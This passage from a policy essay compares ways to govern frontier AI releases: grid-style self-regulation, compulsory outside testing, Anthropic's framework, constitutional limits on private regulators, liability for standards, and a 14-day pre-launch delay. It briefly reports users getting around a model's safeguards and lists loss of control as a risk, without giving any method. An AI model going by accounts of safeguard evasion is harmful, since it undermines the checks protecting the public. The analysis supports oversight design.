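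Separating the funding from the developers is sensible, since pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them. But neutral funding is hard to find. Government funding brings political pressure, and some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. Most people who write electrical standards also do so on their employers' time. If a ban on developer funding covered salaries, engineers from the frontier developers could not help draft AI specifications, and the committee would lose much of its knowledge. A better rule would let these engineers contribute and vote as a minority, while neutral funding paid for the staff and outside experts.

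In an article for CEPA, Christopher Covino proposes regulating AI the way the electricity grid is regulated. An industry body would write and enforce the standards, and a federal agency would approve them and could ask for new ones. Covino wants the rules to cover developers as well as the businesses that use their products. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike led Delta to cancel flights, and Covino expected the airline to face investigations while CrowdStrike escaped legal consequences. He also thinks self-regulation has a better chance in Congress than a new agency, and points to a Republican bill, supported by the water industry, that would have a private body set cybersecurity rules for water utilities. He accepts that critics will worry about lax standards, and wants civil society involved and a technically competent agency in charge.

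Writing and approving a grid standard can take years, which is too slow for someone with 14 days. The grid's regional coordinators would be a more useful model. They watch the network around the clock and can order a company to cut off customers within minutes if that prevents a wider blackout. The company normally has to obey before it can dispute the order. Covino does not discuss these coordinators, but a similar duty officer for AI could act before the launch.

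Graham Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, is more sceptical of self-regulation. Steele would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role and democratic oversight the leading one.

### An authority like the one for aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei calls for compulsory outside testing of frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Either an agency or private organisations that it authorises could do the testing, and the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. Before the essay, Anthropic had mostly campaigned for laws requiring companies to disclose what they do, partly because nobody knew which risks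 would appear first.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) turns this into a detailed proposal. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but independent evaluators would see the unredacted risk reports and publish their opinions. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Evaluators could be paid from a common fund. These ideas resemble the changes that worked in Gujarat.

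The comparison with aviation goes only so far. A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless somebody stopped it, and the only licences under discussion are for evaluators. In one version, the agency could act only in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
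2. The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could not rely on its own view of the risk, and lawmakers could require it to go to court for every penalty. These limits would guard against interventions like the export controls of June 2026, which the government imposed without an agreed test. It imposed them days after the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, after discovering that users could get around the model's safeguards (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US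 Order*, 2026).

Under these limits, the agency would have to let a release stand even if its own experts could see a danger that the evaluator had missed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a regulator with narrow powers, although it also proposes fines that would apply to it.

In the water plant case, Anthropic's framework might not prevent the launch. The evaluator's main duty is to review the developer's latest risk report, which could be nearly six months old. The developer would describe the new ability in a document it publishes with the model. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on the developer's next models or, in extreme cases, limits on the model already in use. If the danger was imminent, lawmakers could let the agency impose a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Amodei's essay suggests something stricter, and a law based on it would need to require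 the outside test to finish before the launch.

Others want the government to write the rules as well. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and the right for states to keep passing stricter laws. The government could meet these demands and still use practitioners' drafts, as the new audit board did in 2003, if it had enough experts to judge and change the drafts.

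That month OpenAI endorsed independent audits under a bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published principles that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The details will matter more than the endorsements. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June blueprint covered overriding state laws in much more depth than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models.

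### Constitutional limits on a private regulator

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial power over AI. Government has too little expertise and moves too slowly, and other countries might trust an independent body more than an American agency. But he warns that supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

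The main barrier is that Congress cannot simply hand government power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission decided. Private bodies may therefore help a public agency, but the agency must stay in charge.

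Recent cases show how much control the agency needs. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a law under which a private body wrote safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than check that the rules were consistent with the law. Congress quickly gave the commission power to change the rules, and other appeals courts upheld that arrangement. But judges have disagreed about the racing body's power to enforce its rules. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision.

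A private AI body would face the same objection if it blocked a model by itself. The developer of the water plant model could ask a court to suspend the block until a public agency had reviewed it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to review every block within a few days, but that would work only if the agency had its own technical staff. Congress would also have to pass a law, because a president cannot create a new power to block releases by order alone. This limits what the stalled draft order described by The Information could have done.

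The more government power an AI body has, the harder it is to keep it independent of the president, which is a problem for people who, like Gadinis, want a body that the White House cannot control. In 2010 the Supreme Court decided that Congress had protected the members of the company audit board too strongly from dismissal, and it let the SEC remove them at will. An independent body could safely write specifications and publish test results, but the power to stop a release would probably have to stay with an agency, with judges as the main protection against political misuse.

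### What courts would do with early standards

Suppose the developer launches the model on time, and two months later someone uses it to poison a town's water. The residents sue for negligence, and the developer responds that it followed a published AI safety standard.

Complying with a standard would help the developer in court but probably not protect it from liability. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed a fairly small set of American decisions on standards in technology cases and found that compliance almost never decided a case and that failing to comply was rarely enough to lose one. Courts mostly treated a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have known and done, in keeping with the *T.J. Hooper* ruling on tugs without radios.

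AI standards will probably carry less weight in court than older ones. Standards for railway brakes and car safety followed years of accidents, so a court could treat them as a summary of experience. Committees are writing AI standards before there is much comparable experience with AI. A judge therefore has less reason to assume that an AI standard covers the right hazards, or that a company that meets it has done enough.

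The residents' lawyers could also use the warning from the head of testing, which would show that the company knew about the danger. A rival's stronger filter would show that a better precaution was possible. A standard written after the attack might show this too, although courts try to stop juries from judging with hindsight. If the company had broken its own safety framework, the residents could present that as evidence of carelessness. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, which is a good argument for having somebody else specify what a framework must contain.

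A standard can give a company little protection in court. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the judge let Tesla cite an engineering standard for classifying driver-assistance systems as evidence that its system needed a driver's full attention, but in 2025 the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

Legislators can give standards more force by attaching legal presumptions to compliance. Some American states presume that a product is not defective if it met certain government standards, although an injured person can usually challenge that presumption. The EU's presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act and does not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with a federal AI law would not shield a company from state lawsuits. That seems right while the standards are new, because a company that is safe from lawsuits has less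 reason to fix problems the standards missed.

It may take years to find out how courts will treat these standards. Character.AI, a chatbot company, reportedly agreed in January 2026 to settle a prominent lawsuit over a user's death, and such settlements leave no ruling for other judges to follow.

### Warning the government before launch

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who pays for the checks | Who could stop the launch |
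|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private standards alone | Standards committees | The company or an auditor it hires | The company | Only the company |
| California's SB 53 | The company, on topics set by law | State officials, mostly from the company's documents | The company and taxpayers | Only the company |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and others | The company, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The company and the EU | The Commission, normally after release |
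| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with developers' help at first | The body's testers | Mostly industry | The body, once its tests are compulsory |
| Covino's grid model | An industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body | Not specified | Depends on the law |
| Anthropic's framework | The company, while an agency sets standards for evaluators | Independent evaluators | Developers, a common fund or the government | An agency or a court, mostly after release |

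None of these designs clearly requires a developer to report its own test results to a public authority early enough for the authority to act before launch. The body Hassabis proposes comes closest, because its testers would have the model, but they might not find what the developer found.

A law could close this gap by requiring developers to report certain test results within two days. An agency could then delay the release for up to 14 days while independent testers checked the safeguards, and would need a court's permission to delay it further. The agency would not need to write detailed technical rules or approve every model.

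Such a delay would sometimes be a mistake. If the new model would earn $5 billion a year, a 14-day delay would postpone about $190 million of revenue. If an unsafe launch could cause $10 billion of damage, and the delay gave the developer time to prevent it, the delay would be worth that cost when the chance of such damage was above about 2 per cent. Counting what customers lose by waiting would raise that threshold, and counting deaths would lower it. The power therefore makes sense only for a few severe hazards.

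Practitioners are the best people to draft the list of results developers must report, because they know which results are alarming and which are routine. They should agree on the list before any of their employers has a launch at stake.
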